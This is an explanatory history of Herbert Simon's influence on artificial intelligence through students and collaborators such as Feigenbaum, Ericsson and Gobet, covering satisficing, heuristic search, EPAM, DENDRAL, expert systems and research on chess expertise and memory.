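# Herbert Simon's influence on AI through students and collaborators

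## Simon's ideas and the people who learned them from him

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who helped found artificial intelligence. He trained in political science at the University of Chicago, studied how organisations make decisions, and from 1949 taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967. In the mid-1950s he and Allen Newell, a researcher from the RAND Corporation in California, began to write programs that solved problems roughly as people do. They shared the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. He saw all this as one subject, and told a student that he was a "monomaniac" about decision-making. *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* quotes the remark from an obituary in *Science*.

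Simon's overriding preoccupation was how a mind or machine that cannot examine every possibility can still act intelligently. Five people who studied or worked with him developed their own answers. Edward Feigenbaum emphasized specialist knowledge, Anders Ericsson emphasized practice, and Fernand Gobet emphasized remembered patterns, while Kenneth Kotovsky and Pat Langley looked for general rules of discovery. All of them started from Simon's answer, which he had drafted for economists before he learned to program a computer.

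### Choices that are good enough

Economists of the time assumed a decision maker who knows every option, can put a value on every outcome and picks the option with the highest value. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complicated. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a RAND draft of 1953, he proposed a model for organisms of "limited computational ability". He treated an animal's capacity to calculate as a limit on what it can do, like its top speed. He later used the term bounded rationality for the general view that people and machines decide with limited time, knowledge and computing power, and so cannot examine every option to find the best one.

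The 1955 journal version of Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* contains the mathematics of satisficing. A classical maximiser needs a value V(s) for every outcome s and the probability P_a(s) that option a leads to it, and then picks the option with the largest sum of P_a(s)V(s). Simon let V take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. In satisficing, the chooser identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. If the options come up one at a time, the chooser takes the first one that passes this test and stops searching.

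Simon's own example of satisficing is the sale of a house by someone who regards $15,000 as acceptable. If the offers on five successive days are $13,800, $14,500, $15,600, $14,900 and $17,200, the satisficer sells on the third day for $15,600 and never learns of the $17,200 offer. Simon answered the objection that any sane seller prefers the larger sum by saying that sellers often have to accept or refuse each offer before they see the next, so they can't compare the two.

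He also worked out what a seller with full information would do. Suppose each day's best offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and the house must be sold by day three. On day three the seller takes whatever is offered, which averages $15,000, so on day two it makes sense to refuse anything below $15,000. Half the time an offer of $16,000 or $18,000 arrives on day two, and half the time the seller waits, so the average sale price at the start of that day is $16,000. On day one, the seller should therefore refuse anything below $16,000. In Simon's general result, the lowest price worth accepting on any day equals the expected sale price if the house does not sell that day. To calculate it, the seller needs to know the odds of every offer on every later day. Simon thought that real sellers instead start high, watch what offers come in and adjust.

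The standard for a satisfactory option, which psychologists call the aspiration level, rises when such options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A more persistent chooser may keep the standard unchanged and look for options beyond the original list. Each goal can also have its own standard. A job, for example, is acceptable if the pay, the climate and the work each reach their minimum, so the chooser never has to decide how much extra pay would make up for bad weather.

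Simon used chess to get a rough idea of how much a player could reduce the search. Eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal lines of play. He examined fewer than 100 by looking for a move that led to a clearly won position and dropping it when he found a good reply. He tried this on only two positions and gave no measure of how good the chosen moves were.

In a 1956 companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon turned from the chooser to its surroundings and asked how simple a mechanism of choice could be and still produce the adaptive behaviour we observe. He considered a creature looking for food and concluded that organisms satisfice and do not in general optimise. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose modern version, illustrates how much fairly direct movement and good eyesight help when food is rare.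 Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important parts of Simon's account. Simon later compared such a creature to an ant on a beach, whose path looks complicated because the beach is complicated.

Economists were slow to take up these ideas. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that respected figures such as Milton Friedman had put the study of how people actually decide outside economics. By then, computing researchers had long been working with these ideas.

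### From choosing to searching

A problem space is the set of all states a solver can reach from the starting point by permitted steps. In chess, the states are positions and the steps are legal moves. Such spaces grow very fast. With ten choices at each step, there are a million paths after six steps. Heuristic search explores a problem space using rules of thumb to pick out promising steps and drop the rest.

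Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Klahr and Kotovsky (2001), in *A Life of the Mind*, call it the first running AI program. It started with the theorem and worked back towards the axioms. To prove Q, for instance, it could look for a known statement that P implies Q and then try to prove P. Feigenbaum, who was Simon's student when the program was built, described one of its pruning rules to the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2007) in the interview *Edward Feigenbaum*. If a path produced a formula with many negations, the program abandoned it, on the assumption that there was an easier path elsewhere.

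The heuristic speeds up the search but doesn't guarantee success, because the only proof within reach may depend on the ugly formula the program skipped. The program also satisficed, in that it accepted any valid proof and didn't have to find the shortest.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, trace heuristic search to two sources, Simon's work on satisficing and Newell's studies with the mathematician George Pólya, who taught rules of thumb for solving mathematical problems. Simon told them that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, the other main founders of AI, had independently reached the idea of modelling thought on computers, but had started from formal logic and did not have the idea of heuristic search. In the first run of the Logic Theorist, Simon's wife, children and graduate students each played one part of the program, without a computer.

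The logician Hao Wang objected that this was a ridiculous way to prove such theorems, because a known algorithm could prove them in seconds. He was right about the algorithm, but Newell and Simon answered, as Feigenbaum told Knuth, that they had known that all along and wanted to understand how people find proofs. That is a fair answer for a psychologist, though it leaves open whether imitating people is a good way to build a capable machine.

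Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS) of 1957, separated the method of search from the subject matter. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal and chooses a step that reduces the difference. Feigenbaum traced the idea to Simon's first major book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He recalled it as new in GPS, but Gigerenzer and Goldstein say the Logic Theorist used it too. In *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) reproduce the program's three kinds of goal: turn object a into object b, apply a step to an object, and reduce a particular difference between two objects.

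Trigonometry was one of its subjects. Here is a small, made-up example of the kind of table GPS needed to show that tan x · cos x · sin x + cos²x equals 1.

| Difference | Step to try |
|---|---|
| Functions of x remain, but the goal is a number | Replace sin²x + cos²x with 1 |
| A tangent appears where none should | Rewrite tan x as sin x / cos x |
| The same factor stands above and below a fraction line | Cancel it |

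The expression contains functions of x and the goal is the number 1, so GPS tries the step in the top row. That step does not apply yet because the expression has no sin²x, so GPS sets a smaller goal of changing the expression so that it does. To remove the tangent, it rewrites tan x as sin x / cos x. The cos x then cancels, which leaves sin²x + cos²x. The original step now applies and gives 1.

All of the program's knowledge of trigonometry was in the table, and Feigenbaum remembered the actual table as small enough to fit in a single spreadsheet. He came to see this reliance on a small table as the weak point of GPS, because few subjects are so self-contained.

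Each row of the table can also stand alone as a production rule, which gives a condition and an action to take when it holds. An example is "if a tangent appears where none should, rewrite it". A program made of such rules repeatedly checks which conditions hold and carries out a matching action. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, Newell and Simon's *Human Problem Solving* (1972) contains some of the first models of human thought in this form. Newell and Simon compared the models with thinking-aloud protocols, records of what people say while they work on a problem.

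### Learning from Simon

Feigenbaum came to Carnegie Tech to study electrical engineering and ended up in Simon's seminar on mathematical models in the social sciences, a class of six. After the Christmas break of 1955, Simon told the class, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." When the students asked what he meant by a machine, he handed out manuals for the IBM 701 computer. Feigenbaum, who had never seen a computer, read the manual through the night and by morning had decided to stay with Simon.

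Feigenbaum spent the summer of 1956 at IBM learning to program, and in September he reported to Simon's office as a graduate student. The doctorate had no courses. Simon believed that students could learn the same material from books and that a doctorate was an apprenticeship in research. Students still took exams, including one in marketing, for which Feigenbaum studied with Newell. Simon immediately asked Feigenbaum to find a few principles that explain how people memorise nonsense syllables. This work led to EPAM, a program that simulated this kind of learning. Feigenbaum worked alone during the week and had a long session with Simon every Saturday morning, because Simon kept Saturdays for sustained research. The school's researchers and graduate students met for coffee in the lounge at three each afternoon.

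Feigenbaum told this story half a century later and may have embellished it, but other students describe a similar teacher. One from the 1970s, whom Klahr and Kotovsky quote, remembered years of reading and discussion that ranged from economic theory to the *Federalist Papers*. Feigenbaum later argued at Stanford that his department should have no courses. He said he regretted leaving Simon after only three years because he would have liked more time to absorb how Simon did science.

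An early project turned bounded rationality into a program. Feigenbaum needed to learn some economics, so he took a course from Richard Cyert. For the term paper, he, Cyert and the organisation theorist James March simulated the American Can Company and the Continental Can Company, which dominated the can market. In the version they published in 1959, each simulated firm forecast its rival's behaviour and the demand for cans, then looked for a plan that met its profit goal. If it found none, it re-examined its costs, then its demand forecast, and finally lowered the goal, as the house seller lowers an aspiration level. The three compared the results with the real companies' behaviour. One market is weak evidence that managers think this way, since other rules might have produced similar prices, but the simulation showed that a theory of limited decision makers could yield definite predictions.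 The *American Economic Review* rejected the paper, according to Feigenbaum because its editors did not consider a computer simulation to be economics, and *Behavioral Science* published it instead.

People often describe everyone around Simon as his student, which is wrong for some of the most important names.

| Person | Tie to Simon | Joint publications |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Newell | Formally a doctoral student, in practice a partner | 39 |
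| Edward Feigenbaum | Doctoral student, 1956–1959 | 10 |
| Kenneth Kotovsky | Graduate student around 1960, later a colleague | – |
| Pat Langley | Doctoral student, PhD 1979 | 11 |
| Anders Ericsson | Research collaborator who already had a doctorate | – |
| Fernand Gobet | Research collaborator late in Simon's career | 10 |

The counts come from Heukelom's *What Simon Says* (2006), which lists only the five most frequent co-authors, so some counts are missing. Heukelom also found that Simon wrote 456 of his 684 publications alone. Newell had met Simon at RAND and moved to Pittsburgh partly to take a doctorate with him, but by the time he took his exams the two were already inventing the Logic Theorist together. Langley's dissertation was about the discovery of scientific laws and belongs with the work on the BACON programs. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Pat (Patrick) Wyatt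 Langley* lists Simon as his adviser. Ericsson wrote *Protocol Analysis* (1984), on thinking aloud as a source of data, with Simon. Simon names Langley and Gobet among his collaborators in the preface to the third edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996).

### Later formal versions

Simon's idea also reached people he never taught. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave a precise definition of bounded optimality. Take a particular machine M and a particular kind of environment E. Among all the programs that M can run, the bounded-optimal one earns the highest expected utility in E:

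l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

Here L_M is the set of programs that fit on the machine and V is the expected utility of running one of them. Suppose the machine can run only two programs, and each second of running time subtracts a point. A thorough program finds a move worth 10 points in nine seconds, for a net of 1, and a quick one finds a move worth 8 in two seconds, for a net of 6, so the quick one is bounded-optimal. Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies the same reasoning to people. Researchers work out which mental strategy gives the best result after subtracting the time and effort of thinking, then check whether people use it. Russell, Subramanian and Griffiths earned their doctorates at Stanford, and Lieder earned his at Berkeley. None of the four did a doctorate under Simon, and they knew bounded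 rationality from the literature.

Researchers disagree about whether these theories are still Simon's. In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) build a household assistant on simple heuristics and say that AI researchers have wrongly equated bounded rationality with maximising expected utility. They argue that maximising requires a known list of states and outcomes, which Simon's decision makers don't have. Simon's 1955 paper partly supports them. In it, he considered adding the cost of search to the calculation but objected that the organism does not in general know that cost.

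Proponents of bounded optimality can reply that the designer does the optimising and the agent only runs the program, so the agent need not know what resources its own thinking uses. But the designer still has to know the environment well enough to compare programs, so the objection now applies to the designer. Simon was less strict than some of his defenders. He wrote that the limited and the global views of rationality were not "antithetical", and that comparing the rationality of two decision procedures usually requires a broader standard that covers both.

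## Edward Feigenbaum and the move from search to knowledge

### A memory that grows by telling things apart

In 1956, Simon asked Feigenbaum to explain how people memorise nonsense syllables. The problem was attractive because psychologists had measured this since Hermann Ebbinghaus in the 1880s, so there was plenty of data to test a theory against. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum told the computer scientist Nils Nilsson that he and Simon wanted the simplest memory processes that would predict the data. They never discussed the brain. Their theory was a program called EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), which compared and stored symbols.

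The first version dealt only with the order in which people attend to the items on a list, starting from the two ends. The second learned the syllables themselves, using a discrimination net, a tree of tests that sorts items and adds a branch when two different items end up in the same place.

In a simplified example, EPAM must learn to answer JIR when shown DAX. It starts with no tests, so it stores DAX in the only place available. JIR then lands in the same place, and because the two don't match, the program adds a test on the first letter that sends D to DAX and J to JIR. One letter is now enough to recognise either syllable. To produce a syllable, the program needs all three letters, so it gradually builds a full copy at the end of each branch. This is how EPAM explains why people recognise more than they can recall.

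To link DAX to JIR, EPAM stores a cue with DAX that contains just enough of JIR to find it in the net. At this point, the cue needs only the first letter, J. When EPAM later reaches JUK in the list, it sorts the syllable down the J branch to the same place as JIR, so it adds a test on the last letter to separate them. The old cue doesn't include a last letter, so it may now lead to either syllable.

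| Stage | Tests in the net | Cue stored with DAX | Answer to DAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPAM has learned DAX and JIR | First letter | Starts with J | JIR |
| EPAM has added JUK | First letter, then last letter after J | Starts with J | JIR or JUK |
| The experimenter corrects a mistake | The same | Starts with J, ends with R | JIR |

EPAM forgets the answer in the second row although its copy of JIR is intact. It relearns the answer by adding a letter to the cue, and forgets it again if JOR is presented later.

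Neither Feigenbaum nor Simon had written a rule for forgetting into the program. In his notes to Stanford University's *Direct links to the Edward A. Feigenbaum documents*, a catalogue of his papers, Feigenbaum calls the forgetting the most unexpected result of his early experiments and says the amount agreed with the psychological evidence. He was judging his own program, but a by-product that fits the data is better evidence than a rule written to fit them. The mechanism also implies that people forget because they learn similar things, not simply because time passes.

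In 1984 the psychologists Lawrence Barsalou and Gordon Bower published a critique of discrimination nets as models of memory. Feigenbaum and Simon replied that the two had criticised a net with only two branches at each test, whereas EPAM's third version allowed any number. Simon was angry, and by Feigenbaum's account Bower apologised, "sort of", but said that Barsalou had shown Feigenbaum the paper and heard no objection. Fernand Gobet later built CHREST, a model of chess memory, on EPAM's net.

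### What machine learning took from the tree

Feigenbaum thought EPAM was the first program to grow trees in this way, but he did not study trees for their own sake. He told Nilsson that he and Simon "were behaving like psychologists". Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist in Massachusetts, reinvented the idea and published it as "trie memory", a way of storing words letter by letter.

Decision trees, a standard tool of machine learning, can be traced more clearly to Earl Hunt, a psychologist who worked with Carl Hovland at Yale. Around 1960 they simulated how people learn a concept from examples. Their program applied one test after another to split the examples until each group held only members of the concept or only non-members. It strongly resembled EPAM, and the two groups knew of each other. Feigenbaum recalled using a handbook chapter by Hovland as a source of EPAM's data, and in 1963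 he and Julian Feldman reprinted a paper by Hunt and Hovland in their collection *Computers and Thought*. But this doesn't show that Hunt took the tree from EPAM.

The link from Hunt to Ross Quinlan is firm. Quinlan took his doctorate with Hunt, and in 1986 he named Hunt's Concept Learning System as the ancestor of his own program, ID3. To choose a test, ID3 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy:

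H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

Here p and q are the shares of members and non-members. A group of four members and four non-members has an entropy of 1 bit. A test that separates them perfectly leaves 0 bits. A test that splits them into one group of three members and one non-member, and another of one member and three non-members, leaves 0.81 bits. ID3 compares all the available tests and picks the one that leaves the least entropy. EPAM applies satisficing to memory by adding a test on the first difference it finds, without comparing alternatives.

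Douglas Fisher's COBWEB (1987) belongs to a line of programs for incremental concept formation, which take in items one at a time, as EPAM does, and revise their categories as they go. In a 1989 review, John Gennari, Pat Langley and Fisher himself traced this work from EPAM through Michael Lebowitz's UNIMEM to COBWEB. COBWEB replaced EPAM's single-letter tests with categories that record how often each feature occurs among their members, and it can merge or split categories if the first few items produced poor ones.

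### Working out molecules

Feigenbaum took a post at Berkeley in 1960 and moved to Stanford in 1965. He now wanted a program that reasoned from evidence to a hypothesis, as a scientist does. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, had a suitable problem. A mass spectrometer bombards a compound with electrons, breaks its molecules into charged pieces and records the mass and abundance of each kind of piece. The chemist then has to work out from these measurements how the atoms in the original molecule were connected.

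Lederberg had devised a procedure, DENDRAL, that lists every open-chain structure for a given formula exactly once. Feigenbaum and his colleagues built a program around it called Heuristic DENDRAL. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes the program's three stages. The program first searches the spectrum for signs of particular groups of atoms and makes two lists, Goodlist for groups that may be present and Badlist for groups that cannot be. It then generates every structure that fits both lists. Last, it predicts the spectrum of each structure, discards the structures whose predicted spectra conflict with the real one, and ranks the rest.

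The chemical rules in that memo are enough to follow a small case by hand. The compound 3-hexanone has the formula C₆H₁₂O and a mass of 100. Leaving aside unstable forms and differences in three-dimensional shape, 91 open-chain structures have this formula. Six are ketones, in which a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen is also bonded to two other carbons.

Ketones tend to break on either side of the carbon that holds the oxygen. Four of the six candidates would give pieces of mass 43 and 85, while the other two would give 57 and 71. Peaks at 57 and 71 therefore leave two candidates. If a side chain is at least three carbons long, a hydrogen atom can also move from its third carbon to the oxygen while the end of the chain falls off. In 3-hexanone this leaves a piece of mass 72. The other candidate has no chain long enough.

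| What the program knows | Structures left |
|---|---|
| The formula | 91 |
| The compound is a ketone | 6 |
| Peaks at 57 and 71 | 2 |
| A peak at 72 | 1 |

The reduction is far greater for large molecules. In work the group published in 1970 on amines (compounds built around a nitrogen atom), one formula with 20 carbons allowed 14,715,813 structures. The rules for mass spectra cut these to 1,284,792, and data from a second instrument, a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, left only one. Better reasoning about the mass spectrum was therefore only part of the success, because that spectrum contained too little information to identify a single structure.

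Buchanan and colleagues also compared the program with graduate students and a postdoctoral fellow in chemistry. On one problem the program found the right structure, two students each gave a short list that included it, and the fellow missed it. On the last problem the program missed the right structure and the fellow narrowed the answer down to two. The program took two to five minutes per problem, and the chemists took 15 to 40. As Buchanan and colleagues admit in their memo, the test was tiny and the chemists who judged it were sympathetic, but it placed the program at about the level of a trained specialist in one narrow task.

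Getting the rules into the program was slow. No textbook contained a complete theory of mass spectrometry, so a programmer had to get the rules from a chemist as they sat together at a terminal. The memo condenses several such sessions into a dialogue. The chemist explains how ketones break, and the programmer turns the explanation into code while only half understanding it. At the next session the program predicts peaks that should not be there, and the chemist remembers two more rules after a night of reading the literature.

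The group made this easier by moving chemical rules out of the code and into tables. A chemist could then change an entry, look at the result and try again several times in a session. The General Problem Solver had also kept its knowledge of a subject in a table. DENDRAL contained much more knowledge of its subject, and Feigenbaum concluded that this additional knowledge mattered more than any refinement of the search.

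### The knowledge principle

By 1977 Feigenbaum had generalized this into the knowledge principle, which holds that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its field, not from its method of reasoning. He wrote that programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". An expert system is a program built on this principle that solves problems in one field using knowledge taken from human specialists.

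The best-known early expert system after DENDRAL was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It held several hundred production rules. Under one rule, an organism that stained gram-positive, was round and grew in chains was a streptococcus with certainty 0.7. To identify an organism, MYCIN found the rules that could name it, tried to establish their conditions with other rules, and asked the doctor for any information still missing. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with certainty 0.4, MYCIN added 40% of the remaining 0.3, giving a combined certainty of 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

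Eight outside specialists rated the treatments that MYCIN and Stanford doctors chose for ten cases of meningitis, without knowing which came from the program. They found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the individual specialists on the Stanford faculty. Ten cases is a small sample, and doctors never used MYCIN routinely.

William van Melle, a doctoral student at Stanford, then removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the part that chained rules together, combined certainties and explained its conclusions. He called the result EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". With rules about breathing tests it became PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease, and with rules about engineering it became SACON, which advised on structural analysis. The same program could thus be competent in medicine or engineering, depending on its rules, but was useless without any. This was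 good evidence for the knowledge principle, and also evidence that a general method was worth having. EMYCIN's method, working backwards from a goal, was the one Newell and Simon had given the Logic Theorist.

### Feigenbaum against his teachers

Newell and Simon wanted to find processes general enough to apply to many problems and to check them against what people do. Feigenbaum wanted programs that performed as well as specialists, by whatever means. He recalled telling his old colleagues at Carnegie that chess and logic were toy problems and that they should try real ones. He later pointed out that their paper on chess programs used the word "knowledge" only once.

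Feigenbaum had a strong case. Newell and Simon had chosen problems that require very little knowledge, then drawn conclusions about intelligence in general. A program with only means-ends analysis and a short table of differences has no way to choose among 14 million amines. A better search method would not help much, because telling the structures apart requires knowing how nitrogen compounds break.

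Yet DENDRAL still searches. Its generator defines a problem space, and the chemical rules keep the program from exploring most of it. The 1969 memo credits the program's power to knowledge used in "controlling search". In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon said that intelligent systems solve problems by search and use information to keep the search small, which describes DENDRAL well. Newell had also conceded in a 1969 essay that general methods are weak. He argued that a method that assumes less about a problem can deliver less, so people fall back on general methods when they know little. A newcomer to chemistry knows little, and a theory of the mind has to explain how such a person gets started.

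DENDRAL's success also revealed little about how chemists think, since no chemist lists every possible isomer. Simon considered this a serious gap, but by then it no longer mattered to Feigenbaum. On the narrower question of how DENDRAL worked, Newell and Simon were more accurate, because its knowledge guided search rather than replacing it. Feigenbaum was right that the next large gains would come from knowledge, and Simon's own studies of chess masters soon suggested that their skill depended on a large store of remembered patterns.

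Feigenbaum did not treat the disagreement as a break with Simon. He wrote the essay "What Hath Simon Wrought?" for a 1989 volume in Simon's honour, and he calls Simon his mentor in *Edward Feigenbaum's Personal Comments on the Collection*. According to his notes for Stanford University, his thesis credited both Newell and Simon with the original idea for EPAM, and in 1967, at the height of the DENDRAL work, Simon was writing to him with questions about where it should go. He also writes that the architecture of Meta-DENDRAL, a companion program, came from a 1962 paper by Newell on learning. Meta-DENDRAL worked out rules of mass spectrometry from the spectra of known molecules, an early attempt to get the knowledge without interviewing a chemist.

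### The boom and the decline

Businesses took up expert systems in the early 1980s. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. The most cited success came from Carnegie Mellon, where John McDermott built R1, later called XCON, to configure computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Feigenbaum promoted the technology as well as studying it. He started two of the companies in this market, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. He and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation* (1983), about Japan's national programme in advanced computing, and he argued in Washington over how much the United States should spend in response.

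Acquiring the knowledge soon proved to be the greatest difficulty, as the DENDRAL group had already found with a single chemist. Companies sold "shells", reasoning programs modeled on EMYCIN that came without rules, but learned that customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their trade. According to Senator, this is why the shells failed as a business. Their failure indirectly supports the knowledge principle, since buyers put little value on the reasoning program alone.

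Expert systems were also brittle. Their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Feigenbaum had once met the same problem when learning Russian. Before a trip to the Soviet Union, he hired a graduate student to teach him the language, and the student taught him grammar. He told Knuth that he arrived able to "say nothing perfectly", and he drew a lesson for AI researchers about "the stupidity of just using the rules".

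Upkeep was the other large cost, because the systems couldn't learn and the world they described kept changing. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had more than 6,000 rules and that about half of them changed every year. Senator adds that many systems did only a small part of anyone's job. Automating diagnosis, for example, saved little because doctors spend little of their time on it.

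Investment collapsed at the end of the decade. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp no longer exist, but rule-based processing survived as a feature of databases and other business software. In a discussion among industry veterans held by the Computer History Museum (2020), someone asked whether people still used the term "expert systems". One participant knew that there were still conferences but had not attended them. Feigenbaum said he was retired and referred the question to his colleague Reid Smith.

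### Knowledge without the experts

Senator describes large language models as another way to capture knowledge. Specialists supplied the rules of an expert system, while a language model learns from text on the internet. The model's knowledge is far broader, but nobody has checked it all, and it is stored in numerical weights that are hard or impossible to inspect. To compare the scale of the two booms, Senator notes that eight papers at the 1980 conference of the American AI association had "expert" in their titles, while 264 at the 2025 conference had "large language model" or its abbreviation. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024.

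Senator expects and hopes that the present boom will fade slowly, leaving language models as one tool among many, but accepts that they may justify the excitement. The history of expert systems is a weak guide to how language models will fare. Senator blames the decline of expert systems partly on their inability to learn and their lack of common sense, but these faults do not describe current language models, which have also become much more capable since Senator wrote. The two technologies are more alike in giving unreliable answers.

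The knowledge principle has held up better than expert systems did. A language model has the same architecture before and after training but can do nothing useful until it is trained, so its power clearly comes from what it has learned. But Feigenbaum's programme also assumed that people would have to extract the knowledge from specialists and write it down in readable form, and that assumption proved wrong. The method is also no longer secondary to knowledge, since one general procedure can learn chemistry, law and Russian from text, which no collection of interviews ever achieved. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton took a position nearly the opposite of Feigenbaum's 1977 advice. He argued from decades of such cases that general methods of search and learning, given enough computing power, beat programs into which researchers have built their own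 knowledge.

In the 2007 interview for the Computer History Museum, Feigenbaum still held that symbols were, for the time being, the right level at which to explain intelligence. He said that exchange between brain research and psychology had not been very productive so far. Five years later neural networks transformed computer vision, and language models followed. His view now looks like a poor guide to building capable machines, but it is more defensible as a view about explanation, because a chemist could read DENDRAL's table, find an incorrect rule and change it.

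## Anders Ericsson, Fernand Gobet and the dispute over expertise

Feigenbaum's group had typed a chemist's knowledge into a table. Simon studied chess players to learn what form such knowledge takes in a specialist's head. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked players of different strengths to think aloud as they chose a move. The strongest players found good moves much sooner than the others, though they did not consider many more moves. De Groot remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Top players could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

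### What a chess master sees

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test at Carnegie Mellon with a master, a good club player and a beginner. The master was Hans Berliner, a computer scientist who later built the chess machine HiTech. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and others had pieces scattered at random.

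| Pieces placed correctly after one look | Master | Club player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24–26 pieces | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgame, 12–15 pieces | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random positions | under 4 | under 4 | under 4 |

The master's advantage disappeared on the random boards, so Chase and Simon inferred that he was recognising chunks, familiar patterns stored in memory as single units, rather than simply remembering better. Short-term memory holds only about seven items, but seven chunks of four or five pieces each would cover most of a board.

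Players recognise patterns too quickly to describe what they are doing, so Chase and Simon used timing to identify chunks. They had the players copy a position that stayed in view, glancing at it as often as they liked. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause in the memory test as a boundary between chunks. Pieces placed consecutively within a chunk defended each other, stood side by side or shared a colour far more often than expected by chance, while such links across a boundary were close to chance levels. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of one colour.

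One result did not fit the idea that everyone's short-term memory can hold the same number of chunks. In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4, as expected, but the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise his chunks into larger groups, or fill gaps by working out where pieces ought to stand.

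Simon treated each chunk as the condition of a production rule, so recognising the pattern brings a plausible move to mind. He and Kevin Gilmartin simulated chess players' memory for these patterns with a program that used EPAM's discrimination net, and estimated that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Simon and Chase thought learning so many would take at least ten years. This account brought Simon close to Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, although a master acquires most of this knowledge without writing it down.

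### The student who remembered 79 digits

Anders Ericsson, a Swedish psychologist, came to Carnegie Mellon soon after finishing his doctorate. He recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that he had worked on thinking aloud for his dissertation and wanted to watch someone's memory for digits improve. He and Chase recruited Steve Faloon, an undergraduate with an ordinary memory. Faloon heard random digits at one per second and repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake.

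Faloon started with a digit span of seven, the usual limit. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reported that he had reached 70. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) gave his final span as 79, after more than 230 hours of practice.

After the trials, Faloon described how he remembered the digits. He was a good distance runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sensible time, he used an age or a date. Seven groups of four in short-term memory would account for only 28 of the 79 digits he recalled. Faloon also prepared what Chase and Ericsson called a retrieval structure, a plan of places for the groups. He decided how to divide each list before hearing it, and as the lists grew longer he arranged the groups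 within larger groups.

Chase and Ericsson tested whether Faloon organised his groups of digits into larger groups by showing him one group and asking for its neighbour. He took 4.4 seconds on average when both belonged to the same larger group and 10 seconds when they did not. Another student invented codes from dates and times of day but never planned how to arrange them, and plateaued at about 18 digits. Chase and Ericsson taught Faloon's system to a second runner, who improved faster than Faloon had.

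When Chase and Ericsson switched Faloon from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six. Practice had taught him to store digits in long-term memory and retrieve them, without enlarging his short-term memory. Results from a few students cannot show how much everyone could improve, but Faloon's were a problem for the original chunking theory, which held that storing a new chunk took about eight seconds, because he was storing a group of four digits every four seconds.

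### When to trust what people say

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do not know why they act as they do. In one of their studies, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings most often took the pair furthest to the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. If people are that unreliable about their own reasons, a thinking-aloud protocol is poor evidence of how someone thinks.

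Ericsson and Simon answered in *Protocol Analysis* (1984) that people can report what is in short-term memory, meaning what they are attending to or have just attended to. Saying aloud words that are already in mind leaves the thinking unchanged. Putting an image into words slows the thinking but should not alter its course. Asking people for reasons does alter it, because they have to produce thoughts the task did not require. Experimenters should therefore ask people to keep talking, and never ask them to explain. Nisbett and Wilson had asked for causes, which may never have entered the shoppers' short-term memory.

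Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the rule about interference in 2011 by pooling 94 studies. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's performance, while asking them to explain themselves changed it, usually for the better. This supports the rule but doesn't show that protocols are complete. Ericsson and Simon themselves said that protocols miss anything as fast as a chess master's recognition of a pattern.

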